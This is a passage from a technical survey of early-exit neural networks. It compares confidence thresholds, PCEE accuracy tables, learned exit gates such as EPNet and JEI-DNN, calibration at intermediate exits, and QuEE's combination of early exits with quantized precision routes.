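3. If the accuracy is at least δ, return the answer. Otherwise, continue to the next layer.

One minus the looked-up accuracy estimates the probability of error, so the network stops at the first exit where this estimate is at most 1 − δ. If no earlier exit meets this condition, the network uses the last classifier's prediction without a test.

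Here is one input passing through a network with four exits, with δ = 0.75. All the values are invented.

| Exit | Confidence | Bin | Held-out images in bin | Right answers | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | continue |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.82–0.84 | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | continue |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.90–0.92 | 125 | 105 | 0.84 | stop |

With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the network would have stopped at exit 1, where the classifier was right on only 60% of held-out images with similar confidence.

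Some bins contain very few images, which makes their accuracy unreliable. If the bin at exit 2 held only three images and the classifier happened to be right on all of them, the table would give an accuracy of 1 and the gate would stop. A variant called PCEE-WS smooths the table to prevent this. It scores each held-out image 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, replaces each score with the average over the 150 images closest in confidence, then sorts the images into bins and averages again. The three images might each get a score of about 0.71, and the gate would continue. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two variants never differed by more than 0.15 points in accuracy.

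### Overconfidence at the exits

The table is useful only if confidence and accuracy differ, and at intermediate classifiers they often differ a lot. Mofakhami and colleagues measured the ECE at every exit of several networks trained jointly with their classifiers.

| Network and data | Accuracy, first to last exit | ECE, first to last exit |
|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, 4 layers, CIFAR-100 | 64.6% to 71.4% | 0.093 to 0.117 |
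| MSDNet, 8 layers, CIFAR-100 | 65.1% to 74.9% | 0.062 to 0.139 |
| Vision transformer, 12 layers, CIFAR-10 | 62.1% to 79.3% | 0.051 to 0.299 |

The reliability diagrams show that most of this error is overconfidence. In the vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), accuracy rose by only one point after exit 5, while the ECE kept growing, from 0.254 to 0.299.

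Language models have the same problem. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined BERT-large, a 24-layer model, on QNLI, a task with two possible answers. At layer 4, the classifier gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of inputs. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, any of these inputs that reached layer 4 would exit there with a wrong answer.

Mofakhami and colleagues also give the example of a photograph of a snake with no distracting background. They ran it through a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, with a classifier after each of its 12 layers. Several early classifiers were confident but wrong. Confidence first passed 0.75 at layer 5, so with a threshold at that value the network would have stopped there with a wrong answer. The photograph is not typical of this network, which was underconfident in its early layers over the whole ImageNet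 test and became overconfident only after layer 9.

### Does calibration get worse with depth?

Mofakhami and colleagues concluded that calibration worsens at deeper exits, but Regol, Chataoui and Coates (2023) found that it improves. Their paper, *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network*, introduces JEI-DNN, which trains gates and intermediate classifiers together on a frozen backbone. They measured the ECE of the classifiers in a 7-layer vision transformer, averaged over several data sets and over the earlier training methods they compared with JEI-DNN. The early classifiers had the highest ECE.

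The difference in training probably explains part of this. When the backbone trains along with its classifiers, the deeper classifiers have more layers to fit the training images closely, and Guo and colleagues attributed overconfidence in ordinary networks to this close fitting. In the JEI-DNN experiments, the backbone is frozen and each added classifier is a single layer, so it has much less room to overfit. The early classifiers also receive representations poorly suited to the task.

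The amount of training data also affects calibration. Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, trained MSDNets of three sizes on three data sets and averaged the ECE over a range of computing budgets. It was 0.18 to 0.19 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, but only 0.02 to 0.05 on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. The researchers suggest that the networks were too small to overfit ImageNet. The same architectures had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.18 on Caltech-256, which has images of similar resolution to ImageNet's but only about 26,000 for training. This supports overfitting as the cause. Even on ImageNet, calibration worsened as the budget grew and more images reached the deeper exits, which fits the pattern Mofakhami and colleagues found.

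Two details of the JEI-DNN measurement may also have contributed. The methods it averages over don't train every classifier equally on all images. One of them gives more weight, at each classifier, to the images likely to exit there. An early classifier trained mostly on easy images could well be overconfident on the rest. Regol and colleagues applied temperature scaling before computing their calibration results. If they did so for this measurement, the scaling would have removed most of any uniform overconfidence at the deep exits, leaving mainly errors that a single temperature can't correct.

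ECE also doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. The pretrained transformer from the snake example was underconfident in its early layers and overconfident in its last ones, so its ECE could fall with depth and then rise again. Training the same network both jointly and with a frozen backbone would be a direct test, but neither study did this. PCEE doesn't depend on the answer, because each exit has its own table, which corrects both underconfidence and overconfidence.

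### One threshold for all exits

If exits are miscalibrated to different degrees, a confidence of 0.8 implies a different accuracy at each exit. A good confidence rule then needs a separate threshold for every exit, and the designer has to search for the best combination on held-out data. Mofakhami and colleagues give the example of an 8-layer network with ten candidate thresholds per layer, from 0.81 to 0.90. They count 10^8 combinations, though strictly there are 10^7 because the last exit needs no threshold. If the designer later wants to accept lower accuracy to save computation, they have to search again.

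An accuracy of 0.8 means the same thing at every exit, so PCEE can use a single δ. Changing δ requires neither a new search nor new tables. Other methods also avoid the search. Huang and colleagues' procedure derives every threshold from one number, but that number comes from a computing budget rather than a target accuracy. *BEEM*, a later method that combines the confidences of neighbouring exits when their answers agree, sets its thresholds from the exits' error rates.

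PCEE is closely related to setting a separate confidence threshold at each exit. If accuracy rises steadily with confidence in a table, then requiring an accuracy of at least 0.75 is the same as requiring confidence above some value, which the table supplies. PCEE therefore ranks inputs at any single exit no better than confidence does. Its advantage is that the designer can choose the thresholds quickly and has some idea of the accuracy they will give.

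PCEE-WS met its accuracy target on CIFAR-100, where the 8-layer MSDNet with δ = 0.73 reached 73.97% accuracy. A confidence threshold of 0.73 reached 72.72%, just below the target. But PCEE-WS ran more layers on average (3.02 versus 2.43), so this result doesn't show that PCEE uses computation better. Comparing settings that use similar amounts of computation on CIFAR-10 is fairer.

| MSDNet on CIFAR-10 | Rule | Accuracy | Million FLOPs |
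|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | PCEE, δ = 0.75 | 92.32% | 10.13 |
| 4 layers | confidence above 0.92 | 92.61% | 9.74 |
| 8 layers | PCEE, δ = 0.85 | 93.11% | 17.00 |
| 8 layers | confidence above 0.93 | 93.20% | 16.36 |

In both networks, the plain confidence threshold was slightly more accurate and used slightly less computation. On ImageNet, too, the two rules reached almost the same accuracy for the same amount of computation.

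Temperature scaling, with one temperature per exit, achieves much of what PCEE does. On CIFAR-100, it made confidence thresholds more accurate, though still slightly less accurate than PCEE at the same setting. Adding it to PCEE-WS on the 8-layer network changed accuracy by at most 0.14 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On the underconfident pretrained transformer, PCEE and confidence thresholds again had similar curves of accuracy against computation, but only PCEE could reach the part with the least computation and lowest accuracy. The transformer's confidence was so low that even a modest threshold sent most images to later layers.

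### Large networks for the price of small ones

Designers usually add early exits to reduce a network's computation. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest using them to run a larger network with the same amount of computation as a smaller one. They compared a small MSDNet, run in full on every image, with a large MSDNet that used PCEE to exit early and needed no more computation.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
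|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, run in full | 93.04% | 71.24% | 70.7% |
| Large network with PCEE | 93.88% | 73.06% | 72.13% |

A 12-layer vision transformer with PCEE likewise beat a 6-layer one run in full, by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

Mofakhami and colleagues attribute the gain to larger models being able to answer correctly at earlier layers, but their figures for CIFAR-100 suggest another cause. The second and third exits of the large MSDNet were right on 66.6% and 69.2% of images, compared with 69.0% and 70.9% for the small one. The large network's advantage is in its later exits, which have accuracies of 73% to 75%. It can use them without too much computation because it runs them on only some of the images.

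The comparison also favours the large network, because the small one had no early exits. With PCEE, the small network reached 92.93% on CIFAR-10 using 13.0 million FLOPs. The large network with PCEE reached 92.31% with 11.9 million FLOPs and 93.11% with 17.0 million, so it probably needed about 16 million to match the small one. The small network with early exits was better at low compute budgets, and the large one was ahead only once the small one could gain little more accuracy.

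### What the table leaves out

PCEE gives the same accuracy estimate to all inputs in the same bin at the same exit. Suppose two images have a confidence of 0.80, but one has the remaining 0.20 on a single other class and the other has it spread over dozens of classes. The classifier may well be wrong more often on one kind of image, but the table contains only their average. Smoothing makes that average more reliable but does not distinguish the two kinds of image.

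The table also leaves out the later exits, so a futile input with a low looked-up accuracy at every exit runs through the whole network. Better calibration doesn't correct this. Kubaty and colleagues calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, then multiplied its temperatures by 0.3. This made it strongly overconfident but improved its trade-off between accuracy and computation. A designer could extend PCEE by also storing in each bin the accuracy of every later exit on the same held-out images, which would give the average fall in error for that bin.

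Mofakhami and colleagues describe δ as a lower bound on accuracy, and in their tests the overall accuracy did stay above it. Often it was far above, with δ = 0.75 giving about 92% on CIFAR-10. But the bound is an estimate, and it can fail for several reasons:

- **Small bins.** With 5,000 held-out images and 50 bins, a bin contains 100 images on average. If the true accuracy is 0.75, the measured accuracy of such a bin has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.
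- **Inputs that have already left.** The table for exit 2 includes held-out images that would have stopped at exit 1. Suppose a bin there contains 100 images, 80 of them classified correctly. If 60 would have left at exit 1, and 54 of those are right, only 26 of the other 40 are. The table gives 0.80, but the inputs that actually reach exit 2 have an accuracy of 0.65.
- **The last exit.** Inputs that run to the end face no test. If 60% of inputs leave early with 90% accuracy and the final classifier is right on half of the rest, the overall accuracy is 74%, below a δ of 0.75.

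Building each table only from the held-out images that reach its exit would correct the second problem, but each bin would hold fewer images, and the designer would have to rebuild the tables whenever δ changed.

The tables' accuracy estimates also depend on new inputs resembling the held-out set. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that PCEE handles other inputs poorly. They suggest continuously updating the tables with fresh data, which would require correct labels for some of the new inputs. PCEE also has no finite-sample guarantee, a proven limit on the error that accounts for the size of the held-out set. Risk-control methods aim to provide one, and *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to early-exit networks.

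## Training a gate on accuracy and cost directly: from the first learned gates to JEI-DNN

PCEE's accuracy tables don't account for how much computation further layers would take or whether they would help. A learned gate can account for both. Because training images are labeled, a designer can work out whether stopping or continuing would have been better for each one, and train a small model to reproduce that choice. The model outputs a decision, or a score that a fixed cut-off turns into one. It doesn't output an error probability, so the designer can't check a predicted error rate against the actual one or reuse the model with a different weight on computation.

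### Gates trained from the last exit backwards

Bolukbasi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference*, added exits to existing image networks and looked for gates that minimise average running time while keeping the error rate within a chosen margin of the full network's. They turned this into a series of problems of classifying images as "stop" or "continue", in which some training images count more than others.

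Suppose the last early exit comes 0.6 milliseconds into a network that takes 1 millisecond, and avoiding one error is worth 2 milliseconds. If only the full network classifies an image correctly, stopping has a total loss of 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 and continuing has a loss of 1. The target for this image is "continue", weighted by the difference, 1.6. For every other image, continuing gains nothing and takes 0.4 milliseconds longer, so the target is "stop" with a weight of 0.4. A gate that fits these targets as well as possible continues when the chance that only the full network is right exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.2.

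This is close to the best two-exit rule. The exact rule also subtracts the chance that only the early answer is right. Bolukbasi and colleagues leave out this term because they count only the errors that the full network would have avoided. Futile inputs correctly get the target "stop".

When a network has several exits, Bolukbasi and colleagues train the deepest gate first. They then fix that gate and train the one before it, with targets based on the running time and answer that continuing would produce, given the later gates. This follows the same order as the exact backward calculation but uses trained gates instead of exact expectations.

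The gates are linear models that take measures of confidence as input. Simple gates that received the entropy of the class probabilities did much better than more complex ones that did not. The table shows how much faster the networks ran on ImageNet for a given loss in top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among the five the network rates most probable. The uniform policy is a baseline that does not adapt to the input.

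| Accuracy lost | GoogLeNet, learned gates | GoogLeNet, uniform | ResNet-50, learned gates | ResNet-50, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 points | 22% | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| 5 points | 33% | 20% | 22% | 10% |

The same method gained far more when it chose between three separate networks, running 2.8 times as fast as ResNet-50 alone with a loss of 1 point of accuracy. The early-exit results might have been better if Bolukbasi and colleagues had trained the gates on held-out images. They used the same images they had trained the networks on, and large networks make few mistakes on those, so the gates learned to continue too often.

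### EPNet and PTEENet

In *EPNet*, Dai, Kong and Guo (2020) treated exiting as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each depends only on the current state. At each exit, the state consists of the classifier's logits and a summary of the layer's representation. Stopping earns a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus β times the computation used so far, where the weight β plays the role of λ.

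Reinforcement learning usually estimates the average reward by sampling random sequences of choices, but a long run of "continue" decisions seldom comes up by chance. A network with N exits allows only N sequences, one ending at each exit. EPNet therefore multiplies the reward at each exit by the probability of stopping there and sums the results to get the exact average. This gave higher rewards than sampling on all three of Dai and colleagues' data sets. *To Exit or Not to Exit* (2024) uses the same formulation to account for computation in the exit decision.

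EPNet's gates did best on artificial tasks with clear levels of difficulty. In one task, an image contains one, two or four handwritten digits, and with more than one digit the answer is the largest minus the smallest. EPNet was right on 95.5% of these images, while the best threshold within the same limit on computation was right on 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, EPNet scored 88.6% and the best threshold 87.8%, and hand-tuned thresholds came within 0.2 to 1.2 points of EPNet on accuracy minus weighted computation.

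At a high enough β, the gates stopped hard digit images at the first exit, earlier than easy ones. Classifying a hard image correctly required deep layers, and the extra computation outweighed the benefit of a right answer. A confidence threshold instead sends hard images through the most layers.

According to Regol and colleagues, later papers criticised EPNet's gates for using too much computation. Dai and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results don't support this. Their largest gates used about 24,000 FLOPs per image, 0.2% of the total. They also made better decisions, which cut the total from 12.0 million FLOPs with the smallest gates to 10.2 million.

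Lahiany and Aperstein (2022), in *PTEENet*, considered a trained network whose original training data is no longer available. They freeze the backbone and attach branches with two outputs: class probabilities ŷ_n and a score h_n between 0 and 1 for how far to trust them. The backbone's own answers serve as the labels, so any unlabelled images will do. During training, each branch's prediction is a blend of its own output and everything after it,

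Ŷ_n = h_n ŷ_n + (1 − h_n) Ŷ_{n+1},

and the cost C_n is a similar blend. The loss adds up, over all branches, the cross-entropy of Ŷ_n plus λC_n. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability given to the correct class, so it is near 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Raising h_n saves computation, but it lowers the loss only if the branch's own answer is good enough.

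In use, the network stops when h_n reaches a threshold T, which the designer can change at any time. With ten branches on a 110-layer ResNet, T = 0.5 and CIFAR-10 images, Lahiany and Aperstein got these results:

| λ in training | Computation saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 97.15% |
| 1.3 | 42% | 93.6% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the backbone, so an early answer that corrects one of the backbone's mistakes counts as an error. The score h_n therefore reflects agreement with the backbone more than correctness. At 97% agreement, a VGG-19 saved 42% of its computation and a DenseNet-121 only 9%.

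### Trained on all inputs, used on some

Bolukbasi and colleagues trained the classifiers first, on every image, and the gates afterwards, as did Dai and colleagues. (PTEENet's blended loss trains its classifiers and scores together.) Once the gates are in use, however, each classifier handles only the images that stop at its exit. Dai and colleagues found that at EPNet's early exits, accuracy was much higher on the images that stopped there than on the whole test set. At the deep exits it was lower, because the easy images had already exited.

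The deep classifiers have therefore spent much of their training on easy images that they will never classify, and the early ones on hard images that later classifiers will handle. A classifier with only one or two layers can't fit everything, so training on these images probably lowers its accuracy on the ones it will classify. Addad, Lechervy and Jurie, in *Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Budget-Aware Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, call this the train-test mismatch. They add that easy images also help keep deep classifiers from overfitting, so leaving them out entirely could do harm.

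Two methods from 2022 and 2023 reduce the mismatch by changing how much each image counts in training. BoostedNet trains deeper classifiers to focus more on the images that earlier ones got wrong. L2W-DEN trains an extra network to set the weight of each image at each exit. Regol and colleagues argue that neither method removes the mismatch, because both still use confidence thresholds to decide where an image exits, and their training weights don't depend directly on those decisions.

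### The loss in JEI-DNN

Regol and colleagues' method, JEI-DNN, trains the classifiers and gates together. It adds a classifier and a gate after every layer of the frozen backbone except the last, where the backbone's own classifier makes the prediction. Each added classifier and gate is a single-layer network. Together they increase the computation of a 14-layer vision transformer by only about 0.01%, so the designer doesn't need to choose where to put exits.

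Let IC_l be the computation needed to leave at exit l, as a fraction of the full network's. The loss of answering image x at exit l is

C_l(x) = cross-entropy of classifier l on x + λ · IC_l,

and the loss for the whole network averages this over exits and over the N training images:

L = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_l C_l(x_i) · P(G = l | x_i).

P(G = l | x_i) is the probability that image x_i leaves at exit l. Each classifier's cross-entropy on an image is weighted by that probability, so the classifier trains mostly on the images it will classify. The weight λ on computation has a different scale here than in a loss that counts errors, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Setting λ = 1 therefore doesn't penalize one run of the full network the same as one error.

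Differentiable branching (2020), an earlier method that learned classifiers and gates together, has each gate output the probability of stopping given that the image has reached it. The probability of leaving at exit 10 is then a product of ten numbers, which easily shrinks to almost zero during training. When Regol and colleagues reimplemented the method, they found its training highly unstable and its accuracy abnormally low, though they had no original code to check their version against.

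In JEI-DNN, gate l outputs a number g_l between 0 and 1. The probability of exiting at l, P(G = l), is the smaller of g_l and the probability left over from earlier exits. If the first three gates output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and later exits have probability 0. An error in one gate's output therefore affects later probabilities by addition rather than multiplication. At inference, the network stops at the first exit where the probability of stopping, given that the image reached it, exceeds 0.5. In the example, this probability is 0.2 at exit 1 and 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 at exit 2, so the network stops at exit 2.

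Each gate takes in four numbers computed from the class probabilities at its exit:

- the confidence
- the entropy
- the entropy after squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which gives more weight to the leading classes
- the margin, meaning the gap between the two largest probabilities

Features such as margin and entropy let the gate distinguish inputs that share a bin in a PCEE table. At a confidence of 0.80, an image with the remaining probability on one other class has a margin of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.50. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over twenty classes, the margin is 0.79 and the entropy is 1.10.

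### Alternating between classifiers and gates

The best gates depend on how good the classifiers are, and the best classifiers depend on which images the gates send them. JEI-DNN handles this by training one while holding the other fixed:

1. In a warm-up phase, every added classifier trains on all the images, with higher learning rates for the earlier ones. Without this, the gates would have nothing sensible to choose between.
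2. With the classifiers fixed, the gates train on binary targets.
3. With the gates fixed, the classifiers train on cross-entropy weighted by the exit probabilities. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

Step 3 ignores the fact that changing a classifier also changes the four numbers its gate receives. Training reached the same test accuracy more slowly when this effect was included.

To set the binary targets for an image, the method computes C_l at every exit and finds the exit where it is lowest. Gates before that exit get the target 0 (continue), and the gates at that exit and after it get 1 (stop). Here is an example for one image in a network with three exits, using two values of λ.

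| Exit | Cross-entropy | Cost | Total, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Target, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

With λ = 1, exit 2 is cheapest and the targets are 0, 1, 1. The last layers would raise the probability of the correct class only from 0.67 to 0.70, which isn't worth another 0.4 of the network's computation. With λ = 0.1 it just is, and the targets become 0, 0, 1. (The last target has no effect, because every image that gets to the end stops there.)

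A gate trained this way estimates the probability that the exit with the best trade-off between accuracy and computation for an image is the gate's own exit or an earlier one. This differs from the probability of an error, and the estimate is valid only for the λ used to set the training targets.

Setting the target to 1 after the lowest-cost exit assumes that an image that misses its best exit should leave as soon as possible. This is wrong if the next classifier does badly on the image and a later one does well. Regol and colleagues tried targets that allow for this case on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and got the same results. They note that these targets may be better for backbones trained jointly with their exits, where later layers more often turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

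A more serious weakness is that the targets record which exit has the lowest loss but not by how much. Suppose that, among images that give a gate the same input, stopping is better by 0.1 for 60% and continuing is better by 1.0 for the other 40%. The average target is 0.6, which favours stopping, but continuing would lower the average loss by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. Bolukbasi and colleagues' weights prevent this mistake. Regol and colleagues prove that gates that minimise the original loss also fit the binary targets best, but only if the gates can send every image to its lowest-loss exit, which real gates can't do.

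### Accuracy and choice of exits

Regol and colleagues tested JEI-DNN on two vision transformers, T2T-ViT-7 and T2T-ViT-14, with 7 and 14 layers. Both were trained on ImageNet and then on one of four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, or a long-tailed CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The researchers trained a separate version for each value of λ, from 0.01 to 10, and compared the resulting curves of accuracy against computation with those of BoostedNet and L2W-DEN.

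JEI-DNN was clearly ahead on every data set wherever accuracy was above 80% of the full network's, and equal or better below that level. Its confidence intervals were also narrower, but they come from splitting the test set into ten parts, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

Much of the gain comes from the choice of exits. On CIFAR-100 with the 14-layer network and λ = 1, JEI-DNN sent most images to exits 6–8 and hardly any to exits 1–4 or 11–14. The other two methods' thresholds spread images more evenly, including to poor early exits whose classifiers were overconfident on some images, and sent the hardest images to exit 13. On the full test set, JEI-DNN's classifiers were no better than the others' at the same depth. JEI-DNN mainly used exits 4–7 with λ = 3 and exits 7–11 with λ = 0.5.

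Regol and colleagues separated the effects of learned gates and joint training in an experiment on CIFAR-10. They first replaced the gates with thresholds and trained the classifiers on all images. They then kept those classifiers fixed and trained gates on top of them, which worked slightly better than thresholds but was less stable. The full method, which trains the classifiers and gates together, beat both.

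JEI-DNN did less well on ImageNet. On T2T-ViT-14 it still beat L2W-DEN, but it kept only about 75% of the full network's accuracy while using 80% of its computation. On Dynamic Perceiver, a network designed for early exits, JEI-DNN kept 92% of the accuracy with 60% of the computation. But that result is mostly due to the network, since adding JEI-DNN to it saved only 1 to 2% of the computation for the same accuracy.

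### Calibration and conformal sets

A system may need to report how sure it is of an answer as well as decide when to stop, and threshold rules make this harder. If an image can exit only when its confidence exceeds 0.9, the images that exit include those whose confidence happened to be too high and few of those whose confidence was too low. This biases the reported confidence upwards, and more so at higher thresholds.

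On CIFAR-100, BoostedNet and L2W-DEN remained poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling, and their ECE rose with their accuracy. JEI-DNN's ECE was much lower and fell as accuracy rose. Besides the threshold bias, Regol and colleagues attribute this to JEI-DNN avoiding the earliest exits, which were the worst calibrated in their networks. Mofakhami and colleagues, however, found that the deepest exits were the worst calibrated in theirs.

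Regol and colleagues also compared conformal sets, which are lists of classes that should contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, say 95%. They scored each held-out image by 1 minus the probability given to its correct class, and found the score τ that 95% of the images don't exceed. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability is above 1 − τ. If τ is 0.9, an image with probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07 gets a set of the first two classes. Each exit has its own τ, computed from the held-out images that leave there, unless fewer than 20 do.

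Smaller prediction sets are more useful, provided they contain the correct class often enough. With coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct class) of at least 95% on CIFAR-100, JEI-DNN's sets were considerably smaller than those of the other methods for the same computation. Its coverage was also closer to the level requested.

### A new training run for every cost weight

The main drawback of JEI-DNN is that λ is built into the gates' targets and the classifiers' weights, so each training run gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against computation. On CIFAR-100 with the 14-layer network, a run took 37 minutes, compared with 22 for BoostedNet and 24 for L2W-DEN. A curve with ten points would take over six hours, while a single run of BoostedNet is enough for its whole curve because its thresholds can be moved after training.

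The designer also can't specify a particular accuracy or amount of computation. They must either train repeatedly with different values of λ until the result fits, or change the cut-off on the gates' outputs, which Regol and colleagues call an ad hoc approach. Regol and colleagues recommend thresholds when the desired trade-off is likely to change over time and some loss of accuracy is acceptable. Error predictors avoid this problem because λ is applied only after they have made their predictions. QuEE, a later method from the same group, uses this approach.

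### Joint training without the learned gate

Addad and colleagues (2024) later questioned whether the gate is needed after training. They train a gate alongside the classifiers and the backbone, then discard it. They use the gate only to weight the training images, so that each classifier prepares for the images it is likely to answer. After training, the network exits according to ordinary confidence thresholds, which they set with Huang and colleagues' procedure of letting the same fraction of images leave at each exit. One network, trained with λ = 2, is used for all computing budgets.

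Their first version of the loss, which weighted images by exit probability alone, tended to favour a single exit. They corrected this by adding 1 to every weight, so each classifier trains on all the images but gives more weight to those likely to exit there. On CIFAR-100, an MSDNet trained this way matched the accuracy of a standard one while using about two thirds of the computation. Accuracy fell by about 2 points when they froze the backbone first. They also report accuracies 2 to 3 points above JEI-DNN's at every exit on CIFAR-10. JEI-DNN was designed for a fixed backbone, so some of this gap may come from the backbone rather than the gates.

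Addad and colleagues also tested EENet, which learns its exit policy after the classifiers are trained. On MSDNet, it did worse than standard thresholds. Together with the CIFAR-10 experiment on JEI-DNN, this suggests that adding a learned gate to already trained classifiers often helps little, at least on these standard image sets.

Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks*, use no learned gate, even in training. A deeper exit contributes its training signal for an image only if the earlier exits have failed on that image. The early classifiers therefore become the main decision points, and the deeper layers specialise in the images that the early exits fail on. The paper reports higher accuracy with less computation on average, but on two small benchmarks, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Indian Pines (aerial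 images of farmland).

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) challenges learned gates most directly. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can exit after any repetition. Such models usually learn a gate whose exit probabilities also weight the training losses, much as in JEI-DNN. The paper compares this approach with training on fixed loss weights that are the same for every input, then choosing an entropy or confidence threshold for exiting after training.

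Their main test used arithmetic problems with up to ten operations and a model with up to six repetitions. The simple thresholds often matched or beat the learned gates, including gates with an extra layer. To find out why, they froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The gates' shortfall came mainly from the effect of joint training on the model's intermediate states, and much less from the gates being too simple. On Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, language models with built-in gates and up to four repetitions, the gates were competitive with thresholds but not always better.

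JEI-DNN is less exposed to this problem because its backbone is frozen, so the gates can influence only the small classifiers. Regol and colleagues also tried training the backbone of Dynamic Perceiver, alternating between two epochs (passes through the training images) on the classifiers and gates and one on the backbone. This reduced computation by 2.6% at 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

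## Predicting the error of every later option: QuEE

JEI-DNN has to be trained again for every cost weight λ. QuEE, which Regol and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024, avoids this by predicting error separately from cost. At each exit, a small network predicts the probability that the current answer is wrong, and does the same for each answer the main network could still reach. The gate then adds λ times the cost of each option to its predicted error and picks the option with the lowest total. Since λ is used only in this last step, the designer can change it after training.

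QuEE also gives the gate more to choose from. It can stop, continue as usual, or continue with cheaper and less exact arithmetic.

### Less exact arithmetic

A trained network usually stores its weights and intermediate results as 32-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to integers with fewer bits, which take less memory and less computation to multiply. A b-bit integer can take 2^b values, and multiplying it by a scale s gives an approximation of the original number. For numbers between −1 and 1, an 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127 and s is 1/128. The weight 0.30 becomes 38, which stands for 0.297. With 6 bits, the integers run from −32 to 31 and s is 1/32. The same weight becomes 10, which stands for 0.313, so the rounding error grows from 0.003 to 0.013.

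Some methods train the network to tolerate this rounding. Post-training quantization skips that training and needs only a few images to choose the scales. QuEE uses PTQ4ViT, a post-training method for vision transformers, with 128 images. This approach suits a frozen backbone, particularly a large pretrained one that would take a lot of computation to retrain.

Earlier work had combined quantization with early exits. *McQueen* (Saxena and Roy, 2023) learns a separate precision for each layer of an early-exit network, but applies it to every input that reaches that layer. *USDN* (Jeon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combines mixed precision with early exits in a network whose path depends on the input's complexity. Regol and colleagues objected that methods that adapt precision to each input tend to include the computing budget in their training loss, and so need retraining for every budget.

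### Each route is a classifier of its own

To build a QuEE network, the designer attaches intermediate classifiers to a frozen backbone, trains them, and then quantizes the network at several precisions. The highest precision uses the fewest bits that preserve the final classifier's accuracy, usually about 8. Regol and colleagues added lower precisions as long as the final accuracy stayed within 5% of the original, or 10% according to their appendix.

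The exits divide the backbone into segments, the first of which always runs at the highest precision. At each exit, the gate either stops the computation or picks a precision for the next segment. A route is the list of precisions an input has used by the time it stops. On a 7-layer network with exits after layers 2, 4 and 7, the route 7→6→6 runs layers 1–2 at 7 bits and layers 3–7 at 6 bits.

The cost of a route is its number of bit operations as a share of the full network's at the highest precision:

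c = Σ FLOPs(l) · b_l / Σ FLOPs(l) · b_max,

where the upper sum covers the layers on the route, the lower sum covers all layers, and b_l is the number of bits in layer l. If all layers need the same number of FLOPs, 7→6→6 costs (2×7 + 5×6)/(7×7) = 0.90.

One of the networks in the experiments has 14 layers, with exits after layers 5, 7, 11 and 14, and can run each segment at 8 or 6 bits. Without restrictions, it would have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 routes. Regol and colleagues excluded routes that go from a lower to a higher precision after finding that these routes performed poorly. With the first segment also fixed at 8 bits, ten routes remain.

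| Leaves after layer | Routes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 8→8, 8→6 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| 11 | 8→8→8, 8→8→6, 8→6→6 | 0.79, 0.71, 0.68 |
| 14 | 8→8→8→8, 8→8→8→6, 8→8→6→6, 8→6→6→6 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.88, 0.84 |

Each route needs its own error probability, even when two routes end at the same exit. The classifier after layer 11 receives a different representation after 8→6→6 than after 8→8→8, so its confidence and mistakes differ too. Later studies measured this effect with ordinary confidence thresholds. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that 8-bit quantization reduced the share of inputs leaving at the first exit from 34% to just under 30%, although average accuracy barely changed. In *Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers*, Fang, Chen and Chen (2026) started from a network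 with 4-bit weights and lowered one layer at a time to 3 bits. The decision at a later exit flipped 49% of the time when the confidence there was within 0.02 of the threshold, and 26% of the time otherwise.

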